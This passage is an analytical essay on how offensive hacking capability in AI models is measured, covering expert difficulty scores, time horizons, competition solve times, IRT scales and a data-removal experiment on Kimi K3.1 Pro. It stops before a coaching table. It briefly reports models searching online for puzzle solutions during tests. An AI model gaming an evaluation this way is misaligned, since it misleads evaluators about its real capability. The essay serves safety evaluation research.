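In Irregular's small example, a step scores 3.0 for exploit development, 1.9 for operational security and 0 for the other three capabilities. The exponentials of these scores are 20.09, 6.69 and three 1s. Subtracting 4 from their sum gives 25.78, and the natural logarithm of that, 3.2, is the step's overall score. Operational security therefore adds only 0.2 to the exploit development score. If both capabilities had scored 3.0, the result would have been 3.7. The hardest part of a step largely determines its score.

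The same formula combines the steps into a score for the whole scenario, except that it subtracts one less than the number of steps. Irregular then adds a fifth of the planning score, so planning can contribute at most two points. It scores planning once for the whole scenario because planning connects the steps.

A total below 4 means a newcomer to security research could usually solve the task, and a total from 4 to 6.9 means the task requires an experienced researcher. Irregular applied the system to a ten-step scenario based on a known espionage group. The hardest step scored 3.4, so a newcomer could manage any single step, but the whole scenario scored 5.4. Planning accounted for 0.84 points of the difference, and adding up the steps accounted for the rest.

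That seems reasonable for people, but the total can hide differences that matter for models. Planning aside, a scenario of ten steps that each score 3.0 has the same total, 5.3, as a scenario with one step that scores 5.3. A model that handles simple steps very reliably might complete only the first scenario, while a more inventive but erratic model might complete only the second. Even if every rating were right, the totals would not show which scenario was harder for a given model.

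Totals can also be the same for steps that need different skills. A step that scores 6.0 for exploit development alone gets the same step score as one that scores 6.0 for operational security alone. The formula treats the two as equally difficult, which would be safe only if models that could do one could generally do the other. Irregular's own results by skill area give reason to doubt this, because evasion barely improved from Sol to Astra.

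Irregular writes that the six capabilities can improve independently, and that a model's skill may be uneven even within one of the 21 sub-capabilities that make them up. It calls the scenario total "coarse by design" and publishes the step-by-step profile alongside it. If Irregular is right, offensive cyber skill has several dimensions and the total is a convenient summary. But separate scores assigned by people do not establish that models have separate abilities, because once models attempt the tasks, their performance on the six capabilities could still rise and fall together.

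A better argument for keeping a human scale is Irregular's suggestion that the score can estimate uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what its user could do alone. A model that completes an expert-level step does something a novice could not have done, even if it fails some easier steps. Difficulty for people is therefore relevant to estimating uplift, but using it to predict what else the model can do is a problem.

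### Human time as the scale

Time is easier to interpret than an expert's score because everyone understands what an hour is. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes the same kind of measure as AISI's 16-minute estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results to predict its chance of success from task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success equals a chosen rate, often 50%.

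This closely resembles Irregular's level rule, but with minutes instead of bands. Unlike that rule, it uses a fitted logistic curve, which only rises or only falls and so crosses the chosen success rate at most once. The curve can give a single horizon even if the actual success rates fall, rise and fall again, so a horizon alone would not reveal a pattern like Astra's.

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied the method to hacking. Peters, a software engineer, tested nine models released between 2019 and mid-2025 on 552 tasks from five benchmarks. The best models succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person six minutes, and this task length, called the horizon, had been doubling about every five months. Newer models generally did better at every length, and success fell as tasks got longer.

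On average, then, tasks that took people longer were also harder for models. But the tasks ranged from half a second to 25 hours, and those that took a few seconds involved writing or completing a terminal command, while those that took several hours were security puzzles. Almost any measure of difficulty would rank the puzzles above the commands. It is much more difficult to tell whether a two-hour puzzle is harder for models than a one-hour puzzle.

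Much of the variation between tasks was unrelated to their estimated length. Peters reported values between 0.25 and 0.40 for McFadden's pseudo-R², a measure on which 0 means that task length does not help predict success and 1 means perfect prediction. He considered this a good fit, as people who use the measure generally do.

Some of that variation probably came from the time estimates. Peters had first-solve times for 40 of the tasks and timed some of the shortest ones himself, but he relied heavily on an AI model to estimate most of the others. He also allowed at most 25 tool calls on the hardest puzzles, so a model could fail a long task by running out of calls.

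The models' ranking was also unexpected, with OpenAI's small o4-mini slightly ahead of OpenAI's larger o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters checked the logs, found no obvious grading errors, and attributed the result to noise because each model had only one attempt per task.

Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, announced a larger study with Jack Payne that would use several runs per task, more realistic benchmarks and time estimates from a professional. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks* (NorthSec, 2026), a conference talk summary, describes work with Peters and Payne and an accompanying study of human performance. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a Lyptus Research study that used the same method and tested ten security professionals. In that study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3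 Codex had a horizon of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens, and the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

Three hours is 30 times the six minutes that Peters found for models released about eight months earlier. At his rate of one doubling every five months, the horizon should only have tripled, to about 18 minutes. Most of the jump therefore probably comes from differences in how the studies measured time and tested the models. Peters based many of his estimates on the times of elite competition teams, who he thought were much faster than ordinary professionals. Using their times would make the horizon shorter.

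AISI had better human data for its own estimates. It timed experts on over a third of its puzzle tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Its trend was also fairly stable. Leaving out any one model released before Claude Mythos Preview left the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That is good evidence of rapid progress, but the averages could follow a steady trend even if the order of task difficulty differed between models.

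AISI's longest tasks no longer help establish an order, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of them. AISI could calculate horizons for those two models only under its usual token limit, because without it their success rates were too high for the method to work. These horizons therefore partly measure how efficiently a model uses tokens.

### First-solve times and a 132-minute puzzle

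First-solve times at least come from real people solving the exact task. Cybench, a widely used set of 40 puzzles from four hacking competitions, includes these times. In its original 2024 test, no model working without hints solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) repeated the test with 18 newer models. Nearly all the puzzles they solved again had first-solve times below 11 minutes, which strongly supports first-solve time as a rough guide. The two exceptions had first-solve times of 42 and 132 minutes. The lab calls them outliers and suggests that leading models such as o4-mini may be starting to exceed the 11-minute limit. Almost every other puzzle of similar difficulty remained unsolved.

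The 132-minute puzzle could be mislabelled. A first-solve time runs from the puzzle's release until the fastest team in one competition solves it, including any time when nobody is working on it. If the teams began with other puzzles, an easy one could go unattempted for two hours. Peters points out that teams may also divide the puzzles among their members, so the first-solve time may not equal the time anybody spent on the puzzle.

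o4-mini may also have found solutions online. The Shanghai AI Lab gave the models it tested unrestricted internet access, and solutions to old competition puzzles are often online. Peters caught models searching for such solutions several times before he restricted their access. The lab does not report that o4-mini did this, and suggests that the model may have had particular strengths in reasoning or knowledge.

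DeepSeek-R1, a much larger Chinese model, solved 10 of the 40 puzzles and o4-mini solved 9. If only o4-mini solved the 132-minute puzzle, as the lab's phrase "singular success" suggests, then DeepSeek-R1 must have solved at least two puzzles that o4-mini failed. Correcting the difficulty labels could not remove this disagreement, because each model would have solved a puzzle that the other failed. But each model attempted each puzzle only once, and two models of nearly equal ability would often disagree on a few puzzles by chance. Running both models several more times on the puzzles where they disagreed would have been far more informative than another average score.

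The leading models' results on these puzzles are no longer very informative. Irregular notes that the best models now solve practically all of Cybench, including puzzles that once took the fastest team many hours. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research organisation RAND, describes harder puzzles from outside Cybench that many people could not solve in 2025, even with eight hours and an AI chatbot. People with no cybersecurity expertise can now solve all of them using AI agents.

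## Evidence from statistical scales fitted across many tasks

To rate a task's difficulty, people have to guess what AI models will find hard. Item response theory (IRT) instead estimates each task's difficulty from the models' passes and failures. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, uses a method inspired by IRT to put models from several years and countries on one scale of cyber ability.

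### How CAISI's scale works

CAISI (2026) described the method in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The method uses the Rasch model, which CAISI calls the one-parameter logistic model. CAISI says it chose this model because it is simple and predicts results well, but gives no figures for how well.

CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation fitted one overall scale to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The benchmarks covered cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI weighted the five areas equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each area equally.

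Two months later, CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber alone in its report on GLM-5.2. The data came from four benchmarks:

- ExploitBench, the 41 browser-engine bugs
- CTF-Archive, 285 difficult puzzles from a training platform at Arizona State University
- Cybench, the older set of competition puzzles
- CVE-Bench, another older set, built on publicly catalogued flaws

The report does not give the number of models in the cyber fit or the weight of each benchmark. If all four benchmarks measure one ability, the weights affect only how precise the scores are. But if exploits and puzzles draw on different abilities, the weights also determine which ability the score mostly reflects.

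The unit works like a chess rating. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, and 200 points means about three times. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher would have a 91% chance. On a harder task, where the first model has a 10% chance, the second would have a 53% chance.

On the overall scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of success should be about 14 times DeepSeek's on any task, whether a maths problem or a hacking puzzle. Each score has a margin of error of about 28 points, assuming that the Rasch model is correct.

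Benchmark averages usually show a smaller gap between models than the scale does. For example, if a model passes one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average is 50%. A model with ten times the odds on both tasks would pass them 99% and 53% of the time, for an average of 76%. The odds at 76% are only about three times the odds at 50%. A tester therefore can't check the scale just by seeing whether the odds ratios from two benchmarks' averages match.

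### GPT-5.5 on two cyber benchmarks

A simpler check is whether two models with the same ability get roughly the same score as each other on every benchmark. The table shows results for the four models CAISI tested on both of its current cyber benchmarks.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
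| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5 scores almost the same as Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench and far below Mythos Preview. On CTF-Archive, it scores 22 points above Opus 4.8 and slightly above Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 seems to be better at CTF puzzles than one would expect from its ExploitBench score.

These results do not rule out a single dimension. GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview on the CTF-Archive puzzles is small enough to be chance, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 20% of the time. GPT-5.5 could therefore sit between the two Anthropic models on one scale. ExploitBench would then have to barely separate Opus 4.8 from GPT-5.5 but sharply separate GPT-5.5 from Mythos Preview, while CTF-Archive did the opposite. Tasks with different slopes could produce that pattern, but it is much harder to fit with the Rasch model, which gives every task the same slope.

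The ExploitBench scores are also less certain than CAISI's reported standard errors of about one point imply. A tester would get errors of that size by treating 41 bugs, 16 checks and three attempts as 1,968 independent results. Checks on the same bug are closely related, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's report and 24% in a joint assessment with AISI two weeks later, a difference of nearly three times the reported standard error. GPT-5.5's true lead over Opus 4.8 on exploits might be several points larger than the measured 2.6, which would make a single scale easier to defend.

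Test conditions could explain some of the pattern too. CAISI limited ExploitBench attempts to 300 messages and CTF-Archive attempts to a million tokens, weighted mostly toward the model's own output. The message limit would favor a model that does a lot in each message, and the token limit would favor one that writes concisely.

The table is modest evidence against the Rasch model and weaker evidence against a single dimension. CAISI could learn much more from its records of which tasks each model passed.

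### Kimi K3's score from a single benchmark

CAISI ran only some of the CTF-Archive puzzles on DeepSeek V4 Pro, then used the IRT model to estimate a score of 32% for the whole set. The estimate seems fairly safe, since the puzzles it ran and those it skipped came from the same collection.

Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, UK AISI / CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests on it and estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. The other models' scores drew on more tasks and covered other areas of hacking. Kimi K3's score therefore required more extrapolation, but the chart shows it on the same axis as the others.

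UK AISI / CAISI disclosed this and gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error. The wider margin accounts for having only 41 tasks, but not for the possibility that exploit development poorly predicts performance on other kinds of tasks. If Kimi K3 had attempted a thousand browser exploits, the margin would have shrunk to almost nothing, but we would know no more about its ability at puzzles.

The substitution is safe only if exploit development and the other areas share one dimension. Even a strong correlation is not enough. If exploit ability and puzzle ability had a correlation of 0.9 across models, the spread in puzzle ability among models with identical exploit ability would still be about 44% as wide as the spread among all models.

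On ExploitBench alone, GPT-5.5 would have looked about as capable as Opus 4.8, despite its large lead on the puzzles. Kimi K3's score could be too high or too low. If it resembles GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, its score is probably too low, because the odds of success for Opus 4.8 were 2.3 times GLM-5.2's on exploits but only 1.4 times on puzzles, although the puzzle figure is imprecise.

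Kimi K3's results on The Last Ones support its rank between GLM-5.2 and the leading US models, but not the distances the scale gives between these models. Measuring those distances is the main reason to use a scale with a unit.

### Why fitting one dimension does not test for one

A one-dimensional fit can be very misleading. In an extreme example, two AI models attempt 100 exploit tasks and 100 evasion tasks. One succeeds in 80% of its attempts at each exploit task and 20% of its attempts at each evasion task, and the other does the reverse. The Rasch model would give both AI models the same ability and all 200 tasks the same difficulty. It would therefore predict a 50% chance of success everywhere, which is wrong by 30 percentage points for every model and task. The two ability estimates would still have narrow margins of error because there are so many tasks.

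*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI agents, each a model together with its harness, on defensive work. The 250 tasks required them to find and repair security flaws in real software. The agents were not told what kind of flaw to look for or how many there were. A repair counted only if it blocked the attack and left the software working.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to the results, and it ranked the agents in exactly the order of their pass rates, from Claude Opus 5.5 at 67% to GLM 5.3 at 42%. They explain that this was because every agent had attempted every task four times. When agents all take the same test, the Rasch model always ranks them by total score. The order would have been the same even if the 250 tasks had measured ten unrelated skills.

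The fit was still useful for placing tasks and agents on one scale. For example, 66 tasks had an estimated difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so that agent would be expected to fail each of them more than half the time. But the ranking gave no information beyond the pass rates.

CAISI's scale also compares models that have not all taken the same tests. An older model may have results only on Cybench and a newer one only on harder benchmarks. Item response theory (IRT) makes the two comparable by estimating task difficulty, which is a good reason to use it. But the assumption of one dimension matters most here, because these comparisons depend on it completely.

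The individual results on CWE-bench are more informative than the fitted scale. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues emphasise that the best agent changes from one class of flaw to the next, which is weak evidence against a single dimension. The top four agents are within three points of each other overall, and most classes contain fewer than 30 tasks, so four equally good agents would change places just as often by chance.

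The disagreements over particular tasks are harder to dismiss. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 33 tasks at least once that GPT-6 Astra never passed, and Astra passed 17 that Opus 5.5 never did. If the two agents were equally likely to pass any given task, luck would produce only about ten such tasks in each direction, given how often each agent passed some attempts at a task and failed others. A small difference in a single ability would raise one count and lower the other, but both observed counts are higher than ten.

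The second dimension may not be a skill. Opus 5.5 and Astra each ran in their own developer's harness, and attempts blocked by a safety filter counted as failures. The two models might be equally good at every kind of repair but have different tasks blocked. The tasks are also defensive. Attack and defence both involve finding flaws, but repairing a flaw is different from exploiting it, so the result cannot be applied to offensive skills.

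*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on the assumption of a single scale. It fits a two-parameter model to nine AI models' results on 353 repair tasks and uses the estimates to choose which tasks to run next. This produced comparable ability estimates with up to 29.5% fewer tasks. However, both the short test and the longer ones it was compared with produce a single ability score. If repair work involved two abilities, the short test could reproduce the longer tests' scores while both missed the second ability. The fitted model also requires every task to have a positive slope, so it assumes from the start that success becomes more likely as ability rises.

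### What studies outside hacking have found

Several groups have tested for a single dimension directly, though not on offensive cyber tasks. The results depend heavily on what the tests measure.

The best evidence for a single dimension comes from general benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 language models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance and was closely related to every benchmark. A comparison with random data gave no reason to add a second factor.

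If hacking tests behave in the same way, a model's general capability should predict much of its cyber performance. One result points in that direction. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, applied a multidimensional IRT model to 100 models and 16 benchmarks and found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety. One benchmark, WMDP, tests for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and models score higher the less they know. WMDP scores had a correlation of –0.89 with general reasoning, so models that reasoned better tended to have more dangerous knowledge. But WMDP tests knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack, only part of it covers cybersecurity, and all the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

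A general factor is weak evidence about the models that matter most for safety decisions, because its share of the variance depends on how widely the models differ. Suppose one factor explains 75% of the variance among all models. In a group of leading models where the standard deviation of general ability is a third as large, but specific strengths and weaknesses vary as much as before, the general factor would explain only 25%. Two models near a capability threshold could then have very different profiles on the same tests.

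Like any factor analysis, the one by Haznitrama and colleagues also cannot test for a common task order.

Researchers also dispute what the general factor is. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it is largely a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so scores on unrelated tasks rise together, much as shoe size and vocabulary both increase with age in children. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several separate capabilities, which then influence benchmark scores. The dominant factor disappeared in this model. The model also fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method that used scaling laws to predict performance from size.

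For cyber tasks, this would mean that exploit development and evasion could correlate strongly without sharing any skill. I think the cause of the correlation matters for setting a threshold even while the correlation holds, because it affects when the correlation will stop holding.

A developer could train a small model intensively on browser exploits, or train a large one to avoid them, and size would then no longer predict both skills. Kearns's correction would be hard to repeat on the leading closed models because their developers generally do not publish model sizes.

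Safety benchmarks, by contrast, fit a single scale poorly. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. In a factor analysis of the 134 models with complete enough data, one factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while three explained 77%. The researchers label the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but say they cannot settle whether there are two dimensions or three.

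Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so models that did well on one safety benchmark tended to do badly on another. Such trade-offs are more likely for behaviour than for ability, since a model doesn't have to get worse at reconnaissance to get better at exploits. The three factors are therefore no reason to expect three kinds of hacking skill, but they do suggest that refusals could add a dimension to cyber results when testers leave a model's safeguards on. CAISI switched off the US models' system-level safeguards for its capability tests but kept the refusals that developers had trained into the models.

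Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also compared the Rasch model with the two-parameter model on each benchmark separately. A standard statistical test rejected equal slopes on all eight benchmarks, and the estimated slopes within each varied by a factor of about ten. If cyber tasks vary as much, CAISI's scale gives too much weight to tasks that barely separate strong models from weak ones. There is still a case for CAISI's choice of the Rasch model, because it did better on seven of the eight benchmarks under a criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily, and because CAISI has far fewer models to estimate slopes from.

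### Whether IRT works with so few models

AI benchmarks usually have many more questions than models tested on them. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects item response theory (IRT) estimates. They took realistic task difficulties and model abilities from six benchmarks and used them to simulate results under three common IRT models, across 18,000 combinations of conditions. They then checked how well four estimation methods recovered those difficulties and abilities.

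Traditional methods sometimes became impractical on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle the size but could give unreliable rankings and task estimates when there were few models or the models' abilities were unevenly distributed. Cyber benchmarks mostly have a few hundred tasks, so the traditional methods should often be usable. The shortage of models is harder to fix, and their abilities are likely to be uneven, with a cluster of leading models and a long tail of older ones.

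The simulated results came from IRT models, so the study shows that estimates can go wrong even when IRT's assumptions hold, but not whether those assumptions hold for real AI models.

Slope estimates can also be unreliable in real data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 tasks with the steepest estimated slopes in the first half. In the second half, those slopes were only 28% as steep on one benchmark and 38% as steep on another. Adding mild assumptions about plausible values raised the figures to 68% and 76%. The study used nearly 200 models, so slopes estimated from only 11 or 35 deserve little trust without a similar check.

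A large sample of models can also include many close relatives. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analysed 1,000 models' answers to a general-knowledge test of 14,042 questions. Only 869 of the models were distinct, and they came from 50 combinations of model family and size. Question difficulties estimated from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.99, but this is weaker evidence of a common order than it seems because close relatives ended up in both halves.

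Difficulty estimates depend on the tasks as well as the models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that IRT cannot predict performance on a task that was not in the data used for the estimates. A model's position on CAISI's scale therefore cannot be used to predict how well it will carry out a new kind of attack until other models have attempted it.

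### The direct test that is still missing

Searches of the preprint literature up to December 2026 found no Guttman, Mokken or multidimensional IRT analysis of offensive cyber tasks, although a developer or government may have done one privately. In the nearest work, *CWE-bench* and *SecProbe* fit one-dimensional models to defensive tasks, and *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) uses coefficients of the same family as H to find faulty benchmark questions.

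A study of refusals shows how such a test could work. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) took 81 AI models' results on 398 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and hid a fifth of them. They fitted statistical models with different numbers of dimensions to the rest and measured how well each predicted the hidden results. The best one-dimensional model had a prediction error of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a three-dimensional model, which had the lower error in all five repetitions. This comparison could have supported a single dimension, which fitting one scale on its own cannot do.

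Stewart and colleagues then compared models from different developers after matching them on overall refusal. OpenAI and Anthropic models differed on 13 requests, but on only one when matched separately on each of the three types of request. A similar study of cyber skills could match models on total score and look for tasks on which one developer's models do unexpectedly well, as GPT-5.5 seems to on puzzles.

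In the same study, a one-dimensional model with a separate slope for each request predicted the hidden results worse than the simpler Rasch model, with an error of 0.470 against 0.330. A researcher who compared only that version with the three-dimensional model would have greatly exaggerated the case against one dimension because of poor estimation.

An offensive cyber version would need data with the following features:

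- A pass or fail for every attempt by every model at every task. Benchmark averages are not enough.
- Several tasks for each skill, including reconnaissance, lateral movement and evasion. The difficulties would have to overlap, so that some reconnaissance tasks were harder than some exploits.
- A separate starting point for each stage of an attack.
- The same harness and budget for every model, and a separate record of refusals.
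- Models from several developers, with enough of them close to the frontier to compare strong models with one another.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Suppose exploit ability and evasion ability have a true correlation of 0.9, and a tester measures both perfectly. With 11 unrelated models, the 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 0.9 would run from about 0.65 to 0.97. With 35, it would run from 0.81 to 0.95. A few dozen models could therefore be enough to tell a strong correlation from a perfect one, but testers would need more if the models were related or the measurements imperfect.

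CAISI may already have enough data to attempt a first comparison of exploits with puzzles, though its four cyber benchmarks do not appear to test evasion or movement through a network. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI evaluation in general needs results for individual tasks to become a rigorous science. Secrecy is a weak reason to withhold CAISI's task results, because a table of passes and failures with anonymous task names would let outsiders test for a single scale without revealing how to attack anything.

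## Evidence from comparing model versions and test conditions

A full statistical test of whether hacking skills form a single scale needs results from dozens of models on the same tasks. Comparing two models, or one model under two sets of conditions, takes far less data. If one ability explains all hacking skills, a change that raises one skill should raise the others too, except where test scores are already at the maximum.

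### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

Irregular has a suite of short tasks in three areas. The network tasks involve mapping networks and dealing with firewalls and file servers. The vulnerability tasks cover cryptography, exploit development and working out how a program behaves from its compiled code. The evasion tasks test whether a model can avoid detection by existing security tools. Irregular also runs CyScenarioBench, a set of ten longer scenarios in which a model must carry out a whole attack.

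The table shows average success rates for three OpenAI models. The figures for the oldest, GPT-5.2-Codex, come from Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, and the others from Irregular's report on Astra.

| Model | Vulnerability | Network | Evasion | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 80% | 79% | – | None completed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85% | 94% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% |

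Success on the scenarios more than doubled from Sol to Astra, and the vulnerability score rose by 15 points, while evasion hardly changed. This could mean evasion is a separate skill that OpenAI's training did not improve.

Chance is a poor explanation if the evasion tasks are all of medium difficulty. Astra's odds of success on the scenarios were 3.9 times Sol's. If the same ratio held on the evasion tasks, and Sol had a 51% chance on each one, Astra would have scored about 80%.

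But a score of 51% can come from a mixture of very easy and very hard tasks. Suppose Sol passes half of the evasion tasks 98% of the time and the other half 4% of the time. The same improvement in odds would raise the average only to 57%, because the easy tasks have almost no room for improvement and Sol would still fail the hard ones most of the time. With only a few tasks, a tester could easily mistake that increase for no change.

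Astra's results look partly like this. It solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once and never failed in the other two areas, so the two it never solved must be evasion tasks. If the average weights every task equally, there must be at least five evasion tasks, because with only four, two zeros would cap the average at 50%. With exactly five, Astra would have scored zero on two and averaged 87% on the other three, so its 52% evasion average would describe none of the five well.

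Evasion might instead depend on the same ability as the other skills, but only weakly. The skills would still form one dimension, but the order of task difficulty would probably differ between models. If success at evasion stays near 50% while success at exploitation climbs from near zero to 100%, evasion is easier than exploitation for weak models and harder for strong ones. In the 2025 test by Rodriguez and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at staying hidden than at exploiting vulnerabilities, the opposite of Astra's pattern. This is only weak evidence because the two tests used different tasks.

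A ceiling on the network and vulnerability tasks hides improvement, so it cannot explain the contrast with evasion and may make that contrast look smaller than it is. The network result is still weak evidence, because Sol had only six points left to gain. Astra already has a perfect score in two of the three areas, which limits what the suite can show about future models.

Irregular's evasion results are the clearest published sign that offensive skills may not improve together, but they could also result from a set of tasks whose difficulty was poorly spread. Pass rates for each evasion task would help show which explanation is right. If Astra did no better than Sol on tasks that Sol passed about half the time, a second dimension of skill would be much more likely.

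### Short tasks and long scenarios

GPT-5.2-Codex passed about 80% of its attempts at short vulnerability and network tasks but completed no scenarios. Irregular concluded that the model had trouble chaining techniques without human guidance. The later model Sol scored only five points higher on the vulnerability tasks, but it scored 27% on the scenarios.

Chaining could be a separate skill, but small gains in reliability also compound over a long attack. GPT-5.2-Codex and Sol had network scores of 79% and 94%. If those were their success rates on each step of a 20-step scenario with no retries, they would finish 0.9% and 29% of their attempts, which is close to their actual scenario scores.

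The match is partly luck, since the 20 steps are invented. The calculation also fails for Astra. A model that passed every step would finish every scenario, but Astra finished only 59% of its attempts. The scenarios must contain harder steps than the short tasks, or require something else, such as keeping track of a long operation.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* favours reliability as the explanation. Kimi K3 did well on the short tasks and was the first open-weight model Irregular had seen complete a scenario, but it solved nothing on FrontierCyber, the suite of real products. Irregular thinks Kimi K3 lags behind the best closed models more in staying coherent over long operations and recovering from setbacks than in basic security knowledge.

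The three suites have a consistent order so far. GLM-5.2 completed no scenarios and solved no FrontierCyber challenges, Kimi K3 completed a scenario but solved no FrontierCyber challenges, and Sol and Astra succeeded on both. Of these four models, only GLM-5.2 could have broken the order between scenarios and FrontierCyber, by solving a FrontierCyber challenge, so the agreement is weak evidence, much like the range results.

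### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A new model version usually changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell why some skills improved more than others. Moonshot AI came closer to a controlled experiment in October 2026, when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight successor to Kimi K3.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer builds particular skills and behaviour. The extra post-training included reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, in hundreds of subject areas.

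*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the hacking part of Moonshot's announcement. Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as post-training increased, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the public release, Moonshot removed both but kept general coding tasks. It then compared the result with a version whose training included the security material and tasks.

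The comparison used an in-house test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with its usual protections switched on. Models received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores of 33.3% for Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

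All four percentages fit a test with 21 tasks, on which the models solved 19, 17, 7 and 18. If the test had 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer with the data removed. Even if the two versions differed only on those two tasks, both differences would favour the same version half the time by chance. The percentages also fit a test with 42 or 63 tasks. With 63, the model would have solved six fewer, and if the versions differed only on those six, all six differences would favour the same version by chance only about 3% of the time.

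On a test of only 21 tasks, the released version solved at least ten that its predecessor, Kimi K3, did not. This improvement is far too large to be due to chance. Most of the gain in exploit development therefore remained after the security data was removed, which suggests that much of this skill comes from general coding ability.

The cyber-specific part could still be large, because the experiment only measured the effect of removing some security data late in training. Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which could already develop some exploits and had presumably learned about security in its original training. A filter can also miss material, and ordinary programming data contains a lot that is useful for hacking. A model that had never seen any security data might do much worse.

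A lower hacking score alone also does not establish a cyber-specific component. The removal could have lowered the score by making the model slightly worse at programming in general. To rule this out, Moonshot would need to compare both versions on ordinary coding tasks as well. Neither Maier nor Constantin reports such a comparison.

Moonshot's other scores suggest that exploit development did not simply follow coding ability. On the company's in-house test of long coding projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for Kimi K3. Its odds of success rose by a factor of about 1.2 on that test and 8.5 on the exploit test. Averages tend to understate changes in odds when tasks vary widely in difficulty, but a gap this large is hard to reconcile with the Rasch model. Either the exploit tasks separate weak models from strong ones much more sharply than the coding tasks do, or post-training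 improved exploit skills more than the skills needed for long coding projects.

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Kimi K3 came close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks but was far behind on cyber tasks. It was also behind in mathematics, so it may have been weak at difficult reasoning in general. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, as a possible cause. Distillation might reproduce common skills better than rare ones, but that would not make hacking a separate dimension.

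GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model, shows how quickly such a profile can change. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, in the developer's own tests, the model improved most in cybersecurity and autonomous coding tasks. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and triggering flaws, against 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Sol was a point ahead on a general index. Both differences are too small to show that the models really rank differently on the two tests.

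Moonshot's experiment does not show whether one cyber skill can change without the others, because the published comparison covers only exploit development. Scores for reconnaissance and evasion from both versions would show whether the removal affected hacking as a whole or only exploit development.

### Coaching models during a test

The ExploitBench experiments kept the model and the bugs the same and changed the harness. In a second set of runs, Lee and Brumley added three automatic reminders, which they call adaptive coaching. After 50 turns without a submission, the harness told the model to submit its work for grading. When three-quarters of the turns were gone, it told the model to concentrate on the highest capability it could still reach. If the model stopped early, the harness asked it to continue.

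The table shows on how many of the 41 bugs each model reached a given tier, without and with coaching. It leaves out the two weakest models, which never got inside the sandbox.

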